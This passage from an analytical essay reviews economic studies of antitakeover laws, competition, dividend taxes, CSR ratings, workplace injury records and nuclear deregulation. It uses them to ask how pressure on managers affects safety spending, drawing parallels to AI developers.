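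Bertrand and Mullainathan matched US Census Bureau records of individual factories with the accounts of the companies that owned them. The data cover about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995 and contain 224,188 observations, each for one plant in one year.

After a law passed, production workers' hourly pay in the protected companies rose by about 1 per cent relative to other companies, and office workers' pay by about 4 per cent. Companies shut or sold about 9 per cent of their plants in an average year, and the laws cut that figure by about 2 percentage points. The laws also cut the rate at which companies built or bought plants by about 2 points, from an average of 6.5 per cent. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the companies stayed about the same size. Investment in existing plants didn't change either.

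The companies also became less efficient. If an industry's plants were ranked by productivity from 1 to 100, the average protected plant would have dropped slightly more than one place. Return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21 per cent.

Protected managers did not build the empires that many economists had expected. Closing a plant means layoffs and a fight with the union, while opening one means finding a good project, learning a new business and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among executives. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average protected manager avoided both, and suggested that higher wages may have been a way to avoid conflict with workers.

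One result fits Williamson's theory better. Protected managers employed about a tenth more people in head offices and other administrative sites, and paid them more. The wage bill would look the same whether they did this for company, status or an easier life.

The plant closures are the closest parallel here to stopping the launch of an AI model. The comparison is limited because closing a bad plant is profitable. Safety engineering that loses money could respond differently to shelter, as it does in the illustrative model, and factory records contain no evidence on that.

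The timing of most changes fits the laws. Pay and closures in the affected companies had not moved noticeably the year before a law passed, and the effects grew over the following two years. New plants are an exception, because the affected companies opened or bought them at a rate 1.7 points above normal in the year before a law. They may have brought some projects forward, but the lower rate afterwards lasted at least two years, which seems long if they had only changed the schedule.

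Other results are fragile. The rise in production workers' pay is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only states that passed a law at some point. The fall in return on capital shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2, and could be chance, when the estimates allow large and small plants to fare differently from year to year. The falls in plant closures and openings are much more robust.

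### Where competition did the work of raiders

Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, used the same laws to test whether competition is enough to discipline managers when the threat of takeover no longer does.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of the companies in an industry. Four companies with a quarter of the market each give an index of 0.25. If one company has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.52. The estimated effect of a law on a company's profits is then

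*β*₁ + *β*₃ × *H*

where *H* is the index for the company's industry, *β*₁ is the effect in an industry of very many small companies and *β*₃ is how much the effect changes as the industry becomes more concentrated.

Giroud and Mueller's 2008 draft covers 10,960 companies over the same two decades. After a law passed, return on assets (operating profit divided by everything the company owns) fell by 0.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 1.5 points in the fifth of the sample with the least competition and by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, in the fifth with the most.

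The laws had no effect on capital spending, so Giroud and Mueller also found no empire building. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies all rose, but only in uncompetitive industries. In their view, managers had stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and departments that wanted bigger budgets.

Share prices moved in the same direction. Around the first newspaper reports of a law, the shares of affected companies fell by 0.32 per cent relative to the return predicted from the market's movements. The fall was 0.54 per cent in more concentrated industries and too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation in the others.

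These findings suggest that much slack appears only when a company lacks both rivals and threatening owners. An AI company whose founder has a controlling vote is already safe from raiders, so if it outlasted its competitors, it would be in the same position as the companies whose returns fell most.

It is much harder to tell what the extra spending bought. Giroud and Mueller treat the quiet life as closely related to the idea that managers share rents with their staff to make their own lives comfortable. Berger and Hannan faced the same ambiguity with the costs of banks in concentrated markets. Overheads include the press office and the staff who check that the company follows its own rules, so a rise in overheads could reflect plusher offices, a bigger policy team or real diligence.

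Giroud and Mueller's later paper, *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, reported that companies with weak governance made more acquisitions that destroyed value, again only in uncompetitive industries. It also found that activist hedge funds were more likely to target these companies, so investors sometimes bring back the pressure that a company has escaped. Because the paper compared companies whose governance already differed, it is weaker evidence of cause than the changes in law, but it does suggest that some sheltered managers build empires.

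### What the critics did to the experiment

By 2018 at least 78 further articles and working papers had used antitakeover laws to study outcomes as varied as debt, patents and compliance with workplace safety rules. If the laws had no effect and researchers tested 78 unrelated outcomes at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, about four would appear statistically significant by chance. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2023) warn about this problem in *Reusing Natural Experiments*.

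Karpoff and Wittry (2013) made a more specific criticism in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, a working paper that became *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018). They argued that many companies in the "before" group already had strong protection against takeovers. From 1968 to 1981, 38 states passed earlier antitakeover laws, which made bidders file long disclosures in advance, let state officials delay offers and sometimes exposed bidders to prison. The Supreme Court effectively struck down those laws in June 1982.

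Massachusetts, for example, protected its companies from 1976 until the ruling, then passed a business combination law in 1989. A researcher who compares the years before and after 1989 treats the earlier period as unprotected, although protection was very strong for nearly half of it. If investment fell after 1989, it is hard to know whether an increase or a decrease in protection caused the fall.

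Companies could also defend themselves with a poison pill, a plan that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive by issuing cheap new shares to everyone except the bidder. The highest court in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, approved poison pills in 1985, three years before the state's business combination law. A board can adopt one within a day. Catan and Kahan argued in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* that antitakeover laws therefore added little to companies' existing defences.

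Karpoff and Wittry also doubted that the laws were always imposed on companies from outside. They listed 46 companies that had promoted 49 antitakeover laws, some very successfully. For example, Mesa Petroleum announced in July 1987 that it planned to buy a stake in Boeing, and Washington State passed a business combination law within two weeks.

They then repeated the usual tests on seven outcomes, first with business combination laws alone, then adding the other laws, the court rulings and the lobbying companies. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) reproduced their published results. The table gives these in percentage points, and all except the growth rates are shares of a company's total assets.

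| Outcome | Business combination laws alone | With the other laws, rulings and lobbying included |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −1.7 | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| Capital spending | +0.3 | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Growth in property and equipment | −1.6 | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| Growth in total assets | −4.4 | −4.1 |
| Cash | −0.8 | −0.5 (could be chance) |
| Overheads | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Debt | +2.3 | +2.0 |

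Four of the seven effects are no longer statistically significant. But protected managers may still have slacked, because return on assets also fell after states passed other kinds of antitakeover law, by 1.1 points where a law endorsed poison pills and by 2.1 points where a law took away a raider's votes. Karpoff and Wittry concluded that researchers had attributed the effects to the wrong law. They reached a similar conclusion about a study that had found fewer patents at protected companies. The link with business combination laws disappeared, but patents still fell where states endorsed poison pills.

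One simulation used invented data in which the earlier generation of laws had an effect and business combination laws had none. The usual method still showed a statistically significant effect of business combination laws in 52 per cent of attempts, when a sound method would have done so in about 10 per cent.

Baker went further and questioned the estimation method. New York passed its business combination law in 1985 and Delaware in 1988. The usual method compares Delaware's companies partly with New York's, which may still be changing because of their own law. If profits in New York are still falling, the harm in Delaware can look smaller than it is, or even look like a gain. Baker compared newly protected companies only with suitable companies that were not yet protected, over the five years on either side of a law. Nearly all the estimated effects then came out close to zero. Some of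 the earlier findings had come from trends that began before the laws.

The evidence was slightly stronger for endorsements of poison pills, with signs of higher overheads and debt. When Baker tried another method, only the rise in debt remained, and even that was uncertain. Standard theory predicts that debt should fall, because managers under less pressure should dislike the discipline of having to repay lenders. Baker also pointed out that most of the changes between the two columns of Karpoff and Wittry's results are small enough to be due to chance, so labelling results "significant" or "not significant" may exaggerate the effect of the extra controls.

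Both critiques used company accounts. Karpoff and Wittry did not have the Census Bureau's factory records, and Baker used the outcomes they had chosen, so neither retested wages, plant closures or plant openings directly. Two checks in the original plant study address some of the objections. When Bertrand and Mullainathan kept only the years from 1987 to 1995, well after the earlier laws had ceased to apply, closures still fell by 1.7 points and openings by 1.4. When they dropped all Delaware companies, where the poison pill was most legally secure, closures fell by 2.5 points and openings by 1.4. Baker's objection, which they could not have known about, still applies, as it does to any estimate that mixes early and late laws.

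A flaw in the method could also produce Giroud and Mueller's split between competitive and uncompetitive industries, but only if it affected concentrated industries much more than competitive ones. That could happen if profits in the two groups were already on different paths. The share price evidence avoids some of this difficulty because it requires only a few days of data around a news report. If the laws had been completely redundant, investors should have ignored them. But investors may have been reacting to the lost chance of a generous offer from a raider rather than expecting lazier management.

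The laws are still reasonable evidence that protected managers put off painful decisions, but they are poor evidence of how much the delays cost. The evidence about plants is stronger than the evidence about profits.

### A tax cut that made good causes dearer

Antitakeover laws reduced pressure on managers. The US government's 2003 cut in the top tax rate on dividends, from 35 to 15 per cent, had nearly the opposite effect. Managers who owned shares kept more of each dollar they received in dividends, so they gave up more when the company spent money on something else. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, used the change to test whether managers treat corporate responsibility as a personal indulgence.

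In this example, a manager gets 1.5 cents' worth of personal satisfaction from each dollar the company gives to a good cause. The table shows how much the manager would receive after tax if the company paid out that dollar as a dividend instead. The numbers are invented.

| Manager's share of the company | Before the tax cut | After the tax cut | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.065 cents | 0.085 cents | Gives before and after |
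| 2 per cent | 1.3 cents | 1.7 cents | Gives before, stops after |
| 10 per cent | 6.5 cents | 8.5 cents | Never gives |

Using a fuller model in which managers can also invest in profitable projects, Cheng and colleagues showed that the tax cut changes the behaviour only of managers with a moderate stake. This pattern is a better test than a general decline would be, because many things besides tax might have made all companies less generous after 2003, but few would have done so only where managers owned a moderate share.

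They sorted companies into three equal groups by executive ownership in 2001 and 2002, and tracked the companies' social responsibility ratings. Ratings fell on average after the tax cut. By the end of 2004, the middle group's ratings had fallen by 0.22 standard deviations more than the high-ownership group's and 0.14 more than the low-ownership group's. If ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.22 standard deviations moves a company from 50th to about 59th in a ranking of 100.

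The comparison with the low-ownership group is the weaker of the two. It was significant only at the loosest conventional level, and the gap had shrunk to 0.10 by the end of 2006, while the gap with the high-ownership group had grown to 0.29. Without a clear difference on both sides, the pattern starts to look as if it simply depends on how much managers own.

The prediction also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2012 post about an earlier version, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the tax cut should have raised the cost of pet projects especially where insiders owned little. By 2013 their model predicted that insiders with the smallest stakes would hardly respond. The newer reasoning is better, since a manager who owns almost nothing gains almost nothing from a lower tax on dividends. But they refined the prediction after a first round of tests, which makes it less impressive than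 one made at the start.

The second test used shareholder votes. Investors sometimes propose changes to how a company is governed. These proposals don't bind the board, but boards are much more likely to act on one that narrowly passes than on one that narrowly fails. Companies where a proposal won 51 per cent of the vote should otherwise closely resemble those where it won 49, so the test compared narrow passes with narrow failures. In the year of the vote, responsibility ratings grew by about 0.6 points less where proposals had narrowly passed, a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

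Cheng and colleagues published the study in a journal ten years later, in 2023. They begin the new abstract by acknowledging "mixed evidence" on whether extra spending on responsibility comes from managers' misaligned interests. They keep both tests and add that companies with moderate insider ownership rose in value relative to others after the tax cut, as one would expect if their managers had been giving away more than shareholders liked.

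All versions are about the last dollar a company spends on responsibility. Much of the rest may be profitable, which is how business leaders prefer to describe it. The Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight* on the article notes that chief executives who backed the Business Roundtable's statement on corporate purpose argue that responsibility should serve shareholders. Both views can be right if managers fund the profitable causes first and then go on to unprofitable ones. Visible spending in the illustrative model follows this pattern when pressure is weak.

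The result implies that giving a frontier developer's managers more shares could reduce spending both on causes they enjoy and on unprofitable safety engineering they support out of conscience. This is because the tax cut raised the price of every dollar diverted from shareholders, whatever the dollar was spent on.

### What a responsibility rating measures

Cheng and colleagues used ratings from Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), a commercial firm that graded companies on community relations, products, the environment, treatment of employees and diversity. Its analysts drew on public sources, including records of strikes and of US Environmental Protection Agency violations.

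Some of this evidence is reliable, because a company can't easily hide a strike or a pollution fine. But analysts who work from public information will notice a new charitable foundation sooner than a well-maintained valve. A company with poor maintenance can have the same clean record as a careful one until something breaks. Cheng and colleagues found that ratings also rise with charitable donations, so a rating may fall because a company gave less to charity, with no change in its pollution control.

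They accept that the ratings are imperfect, but argue that the errors make the estimates less precise without biasing them. This is true if the errors are unrelated to the tax cut. But if managers under new pressure cut the budget for publicising their good works, ratings would fall even where the good works continued. The ratings can't distinguish cuts in good works from cuts in publicity, though in either case managers spent less on being seen to do good.

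The study therefore supports the view that managers buy visible commitments as an amenity. It does not show what they did about laborious work that raters could not see. By the logic of the previous section, the same tax cut could have made managers more diligent about any hidden work that was profitable, and the ratings would barely have reflected it.

Studies using ratings have also found the opposite. Shackleton, Yao and Zuo (2022), in *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon*, found better social performance at companies whose directors and managers had longer time horizons. They used antitakeover laws as one of their shocks. The effect was stronger where long-term institutions owned the shares and insiders had long-term pay contracts. They attributed the result to good internal governance, with secure managers able to invest for the long run.

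Managers who indulge in good causes would also support them more when the law protects them from takeovers, so the basic result fits both explanations. The findings on owners and contracts favour Shackleton and colleagues' explanation, since patient investors who watch a company closely should discourage indulgence. But the study uses antitakeover laws, so the criticisms from Karpoff and Wittry and from Baker apply to it. The positive association between long-term investors and responsible companies could also arise simply because those investors choose such companies.

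Cheng and colleagues mention another reason for caution about ratings. Earlier work by Hong and others used the collapse of the internet bubble and the 2007 credit crisis to link the apparent relationship between profit and responsibility to whether companies were short of money. This fits Alchian and Kessel's view that companies cut amenities when money gets tight.

### Cheques in place of cleaner factories

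To separate show from substance, researchers have to measure both in the same companies. Xiaowei Rose Luo and Danqing Wang did this and described the results in Board Agenda. They studied more than 1,000 small and medium-sized private manufacturers in China in the early 2000s, using a survey by the national statistics bureau. Some had a political endorsement, which brought legitimacy and easier access to state-controlled resources. In return, officials expected them to be model citizens.

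Luo and Wang measured philanthropy by donations, and environmental practice by spending on measures such as equipment to reduce water pollution, emissions and noise. Endorsed companies donated more than the others and did less for the environment. Luo and Wang explain that a donation is a single payment that officials can easily see, while cleaner production requires new equipment, retrained staff and changes deep inside the factory that may go unnoticed.

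Companies sought endorsement and officials chose whom to favour, so it was not randomly assigned. Richer companies probably found it easier to get, and they also have more to give away. But wealth alone would not explain why endorsed companies spent less on pollution equipment. They might already have had cleaner factories and needed less of it, which spending figures can't rule out.

Luo and Wang stress that the owners of these companies had more to lose than others if officials became displeased, so they were hardly enjoying a quiet life. Their donations look like a sensible investment in goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of rewards for measurable work, with officials giving the rewards, therefore fits these owners better than slack or vanity does. In the illustrative model, the return to visibility (*r*) has gone up while the private return to engineering (*b*) has not.

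AI companies that want contracts, permits or protection from a government have a similar incentive to sign its pledges. Luo and Wang advised governments to specify the behaviour and results they want, because companies can meet a general expectation in whatever way is cheapest. They also recommended closer monitoring. If a government asked a developer to require two people's approval for any access to model weights, and sent someone to check, the developer would find it harder to respond with a donation instead.

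## Accident and violation records in other industries

Records of injuries, safety violations and emergency shutdowns at factories, mines and power stations come closer to measuring rigorous safety engineering than donations or ratings do, because accidents depend partly on whether somebody maintained the machines, trained the staff and enforced the procedures. Studies of these records seem to conflict. Some find that safety gets worse when managers have less to fear from owners and courts, while others find that it gets worse when investors and lenders press managers harder.

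### What the records count

Most of the evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at most private workplaces in the United States. From 1996 to 2011 it surveyed about 80,000 workplaces a year, and economists have matched many of them to the companies that owned them. The usual measure is the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 employees. A factory whose 500 employees work a million hours and suffer 30 recordable injuries has a rate of 6.

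Employers keep their own injury logs, and a company that neglects its machines may also keep poor records. Inspectors decide what counts as a violation, but they visit only some workplaces and may miss problems that staff fixed just before the visit.

### Managers with less to fear

Companies protected by the antitakeover laws of the 1980s later committed significantly more OSHA violations than otherwise similar companies and paid more in penalties. Violations increased less where workers had a union. Accidents and employees' complaints tended to fall, but that result did not hold in every test. A missing guard rail breaks the rules at once but may not hurt anyone for years, so violations could rise well before accidents do. Protected managers also paid higher wages, according to Bertrand and Mullainathan, and better-paid workers may complain less. Still, a fall in accidents does not fit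 easily with simple neglect, and the doubts that Karpoff, Wittry and Baker raised about these laws apply here too.

Shareholders can also put pressure on managers through the courts. If they think directors have harmed the company, they can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. Some states have passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they sue, and boards rarely agree to sue their own members. Wang (2021), in *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*, studied these laws using the different dates on which states adopted them and found that workplace safety got worse after adoption. Safety worsened most at companies with weak governance and in industries with little competition, few union members or mostly low-skilled jobs. Giroud and Mueller found a similar pattern in profits, which fell mainly where companies faced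 neither a takeover threat nor strong competition.

After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders sued the company's directors and some of its officers, including the chief compliance officer, for disregarding mine safety rules. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, studied a January 2009 ruling that made such officers easier to sue. Delaware's highest court held that executives who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors. The case concerned a treasurer accused of stalling a bid for a small financial company and did not involve workplace injuries.

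Shen and colleagues compared workplaces owned by Delaware companies with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Injury rates in the two groups had moved together for the three years before the ruling. In the two years after it, rates at the Delaware companies fell by 8 to 11 per cent relative to the others. The improvement was larger where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, which is where the ruling changed most, and smaller at companies that were short of money.

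The ruling came during a financial crisis, which might have affected Delaware companies differently from others. Shen and colleagues found no sign of this in profits, share returns or employment growth. They got a similar result from commercial responsibility ratings over a longer period that excluded 2008 to 2010. However, the injury survey ended in 2011, so the records cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

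Independent directors seem to help as well. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of companies that had to adopt majority-independent boards when regulation changed. Compared with other companies, their injury rates fell by 9 per cent of the average, and the probability that a workplace broke OSHA's standards fell by 17 per cent of the average. These companies had, by definition, resisted independent directors, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

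Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors, are another check on managers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, studied 11,565 workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Companies at the 75th percentile for the number of analysts following them had 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 employees than companies at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 16.4 per cent of the average injury rate.

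Analysts may prefer well-run companies, so Bradley and colleagues also looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage firm had closed or merged. Injury rates at their workplaces were then 33.2 per cent higher than at similar workplaces. This is twice the gap between thinly and widely followed companies, which seems large for the loss of one brokerage, so the true effect is probably smaller.

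They also found likely ways that analysts influence safety. Companies followed by more analysts spent more on safety, more often tied the chief executive's pay to it and discussed it more in calls with investors. Bradley and colleagues do not assume that analysts care about workers, only that they look for things that cost companies money, such as explosions. In 2017 a Morgan Stanley analyst praised the manufacturer TE Connectivity for cutting its rate of recordable incidents from 0.47 per 100 employees to 0.26 in four years.

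Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies with distracted shareholders had more injuries, lower safety spending and heavier workloads. Their managers also manipulated earnings more, so less attention from owners did not free them from short-term targets. Wang had found that weaker shareholder rights did most harm in uncompetitive industries, but Zhang found that distraction did most harm at companies facing high competition risks. The two studies measure different things, and together they do not settle whether competition makes up for inattentive owners.

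### The quarter's earnings target

Analysts' forecasts can also become targets that managers feel they must hit. In early 2005 eBay's share price fell 22 per cent after its quarterly earnings came in one penny a share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel wrote the post about their paper, *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). They suspected that managers about to miss a forecast would cut safety spending or make people work faster to gain the last few cents.

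UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of over 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies. Some of the companies had met their earnings forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, which often requires some last-minute effort. Their injury rate was roughly 12 per cent higher than that of other companies, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 per cent. At the median workplace, about one employee in 24 had a recordable injury in this group, compared with one in 27 in the rest.

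Output per employee was higher in the suspicious group. In that group, each 10 per cent increase in output per employee went with about 1 per cent more injuries than at other companies. Injuries also rose where discretionary spending fell. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a broad category of overheads that includes much besides safety.

Neither a law nor chance put companies in the suspicious group, so those companies could have had more injuries for some unrelated reason. Financial distress is the obvious alternative explanation, but distressed companies should be most common among those that missed the forecast by a wide margin, and that group had fewer injuries.

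Lenders seem to have a similar effect. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, such as a requirement that profits be at least three times interest payments. Lenders can demand repayment or new terms from a company whose ratio slips to 2.95, but not from an otherwise similar company at 3.05. Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*, compared companies on either side of such limits and found that injuries rose when lenders gained power. The increase was larger where companies were short of finance and unions were less active. This design separates cause from coincidence better than Caskey and Ozel's, as long as managers cannot nudge their figures just over the limit.

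Activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in a company to demand changes, may also make workplaces more dangerous. Wang found that after a fund targeted a company, injuries and worker strain rose and safety investment fell. The funds may not have caused this, since they choose their targets and may pick companies already in decline. But Giroud and Mueller had found that these funds tend to target sheltered companies in uncompetitive industries, so Wang's finding suggests that pressure on managers who have had a quiet life may also weaken safety work.

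### Money, haste and cheap imports

A company may also neglect safety because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with debt and with unexpected losses of cash, and fell when companies unexpectedly received more. They also found that companies with more injuries were worth less. Shen and colleagues, summarising these results, report that an increase of one standard deviation in injury rates went with a 6.1 per cent fall in a company's value. If injuries caused that fall, managers short of cash were passing up some safety work that would have paid for itself.

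This is the best support in the records for the claim that rents would pay for safety, but it comes from companies that lacked money. Extra cash may do less for a company that already has plenty.

Extra revenue can also come with a reason to hurry. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose owners cannot control world metal prices. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but also makes it more expensive to stop digging for repairs. Injuries and violations rose substantially when prices did, so the incentive to keep digging outweighed the extra money for safety. When mines received more cash without any extra reason to dig, injuries fell. An AI developer whose revenue rises because customers want its newest model is like a mine in a price boom. A sole developer with income from an established product would be closer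 to a mine that has more cash but no added reason to hurry.

Two studies of import competition reach opposite conclusions. The Fox School of Business's *Import penetration and workplace safety* summarises work by Connie Mao, one of Bradley's co-authors, on American manufacturers from 2002 to 2011. Mao found that Chinese imports raised injury rates. Companies lost revenue and cut safety investment, while workers worried about their jobs and drank more. The increase was smaller where unions were strong, products were more distinctive or markets were more concentrated.

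Wang found instead that import competition reduced injuries, violations and severe accidents. Mao and Wang both tried to isolate competition that companies had not chosen. If imports closed the most dangerous plants first, average injury rates could fall even though no surviving plant became safer, but that would not explain the rise Mao found. Until someone reconciles the two findings, import competition is poor evidence for either side.

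Competition might also weed out careful companies. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that the safer ones were less likely to survive. This is what we would expect from Shleifer's argument about ethical firms if precautions raise costs. But a business that closes after a year has had little time to record an injury, so short-lived firms can look safer than they were. Cohn and Wardlaw's result, by contrast, implies that safer companies are worth more. Both results could be true if safety is profitable for large listed companies, which investors watch, but hard to afford for a small firm struggling to pay its rent.

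### Reactors sold out of price regulation

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI than a factory is, because the accident people most fear is rare and would mostly hurt outsiders. Changes in who owned US reactors also provide something like an experiment. For decades, regulated utilities owned every US power reactor, and state officials set their prices to cover approved costs plus a return on investment. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that such a company gains little from running its equipment well. Its managers therefore had something close to Hicks's quiet life. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices.

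Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that reactors sold to new owners produced about 10 per cent more electricity than the others. They estimated the extra revenue at about $2.5 billion, with higher costs offsetting only 14 per cent of that. Much of the gain came from shorter outages. Some policymakers feared that the gain came from cutting corners, since a company can shorten an outage by skipping inspections and repairs.

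Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this fear with a difference-in-differences comparison of the reactors that utilities sold and those they kept. Unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but their direction was the same under several methods.

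In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman explained that an owner selling at market prices has a strong reason to avoid any incident that could shut the plant. For example, a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 each day it is shut, and saves little on fuel. A regulated utility may be able to recover much of that from its customers. In the illustrative model, moving from regulated to market prices raises pressure where safety work is already profitable. Safety should then improve, as Hausman found.

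Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected what they regarded as problems with the methods and data, the effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, it was clearly insignificant. The median sale took place in 2001, so if new owners had transformed safety management, the improvement should have appeared well before 2008. Hausman replied in a two-page *Comment* (2019) in the same journal.

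The dispute is hard to settle because each reactor has so few incidents. If 48 reactors average 0.7 emergency shutdowns a year each, the total is about 34. Chance alone would often move that total up or down by six, so a 10% improvement would be hard to detect in any one year. Researchers can study more years, but then other changes in the industry affect the results. States also tended to make several reforms at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the sales or the new markets caused an improvement.

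Lei and Tsai's correction undermines the claim that competitive pressure made reactors safer. It does not suggest that the sales made them more dangerous, since the corrected effect was smaller but not reversed. Output rose and initiating events did not, a notable result because critics had expected safety to decline.

Competition did create one danger that no plant manager could have prevented. A reactor needs grid power to keep its cooling systems running after it shuts down, and losing that power helped destroy three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examined grid faults between 1990 and 2011 that had either shut down a US reactor or cut off its outside power, and found that they became more likely after a region set up a competitive market. Under the new markets, much more electricity travelled over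 longer distances than engineers had planned for when they built the plants. Human error and worn-out equipment were not to blame.

Hausman qualified her result in several ways. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumed it rises and falls with smaller incidents. The law limits how much a plant's owner would pay after a major accident, so private incentives alone are inadequate. Her explanation also depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs. That last possibility matters because competition has since become harsher. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office, 13 reactors have closed since 2013. Eight were in competitive markets, where only about a third of the remaining reactors operate.

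That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), keeps inspectors at every plant full time. Companies report the same measures each quarter, including unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure, and a plant with worse results gets more inspections, which it has to pay for. The industry also set up its own evaluator after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Some evidence suggests that this oversight contributes to safety. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is tiny and concerns training rather than accidents, but the scores do measure preparation, which can decline unnoticed. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found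 that reactors that had a longer review before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events. The long reviews may have led to better plants, or the companies that accepted them may have been more patient in general.

Evidence from other industries is mildly reassuring about the effect of competition on safety. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power that found no evidence of widespread safety lapses after deregulation. The long-term safety of airlines and railways improved, but both industries kept their safety regulators, and some of the improvement may have continued an older trend.

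### Who is watching, and for what

Much of the conflict goes away if the effect of pressure depends on what the people applying it can see and care about. Pressure from people who can see safety work and stand to lose when it fails should improve it, while pressure for short-term profit from people who see only the accounts should erode it. A repair may cost $1 million now and prevent an average of $100,000 in losses every quarter for five years, or $2 million in all. But if the company charges the whole cost to the current quarter, that quarter's profit falls by $900,000, and a manager with a forecast to meet will put the repair off.

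The table compares this explanation with each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Who gained or lost influence | Could they see safety, and did they value it? | What happened to safety | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitakeover laws | Raiders lost it | Hardly | More violations, perhaps fewer accidents | No |
| Wang on shareholder suits | Shareholders in court lost it | Mostly after something had gone wrong | Worse | Yes |
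| Shen and colleagues | Shareholders in court gained it | Mostly after something had gone wrong | Better | Yes |
| CLS Blue Sky Blog on boards | Independent directors gained it | Probably | Better | Yes |
| Bradley and colleagues | Analysts gained it | Some visited sites and asked questions | Better | Yes |
| Zhang | Shareholders stopped watching | Unclear | Worse | Partly |
| Caskey and Ozel | Investors wanted a forecast met | No | Worse | Yes |
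| Hass and Hribar | Lenders gained it | No | Worse | Yes |
| Wang on hedge funds | Activists gained it | No | Worse | Yes |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Nobody, as only cash changed | Not applicable | Worse with less cash | No bearing |
| Charles and colleagues | Nobody, as only prices changed | Not applicable | Worse in a boom | No bearing |
| Mao and Wang on imports | Competitors gained it | No | Worse in one study, better in the other | Unsettled |
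| Oregon organisations | Customers chose among firms | Rarely | Safer firms closed sooner | Yes |
| Hausman, and Lei and Tsai | Electricity buyers gained it | No, but the regulator did | No worse, perhaps better | Only with the regulator |

The antitakeover laws are the clearest failure. Violations rose when the threat of raiders receded, even though one would hardly expect a raider who wants to break up a company and repay his loans to protect its workers. Ordinary managerial slack explains this better. Some safety work is profitable even in the short run, and managers who stop worrying about profit stop doing it, like the indifferent manager in the illustrative model.

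Analysts appear on both sides of the table because they watch companies and also set the targets. Bradley and colleagues took account of whether a company had just met its forecast and still found fewer injuries where more analysts were watching. The same analyst can ask about a factory's accident record and mark down a company for missing its target by a penny, so the table does not divide people into good and bad groups.

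Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that plants that were easy to reach from headquarters normally committed fewer violations than other plants, according to UCLA Anderson Review. When the company was struggling to meet its earnings forecast, they committed more. Headquarters could monitor the plants equally well in both cases, but it wanted something different from them.

Private equity buyouts test whether an owner's time horizon matters. Private equity firms buy companies outright and want profit as much as other owners do, but injury rates fell substantially after they bought listed companies. According to Shen and colleagues, the same research found that buyers whose companies had fewer injuries were more likely to be able to list them on the stock market again. An owner who will have to show a company's records to the next buyer has a reason to keep them clean. Pressure for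 profit can therefore help safety if the owner expects to still own the company when the consequences of poor safety appear.

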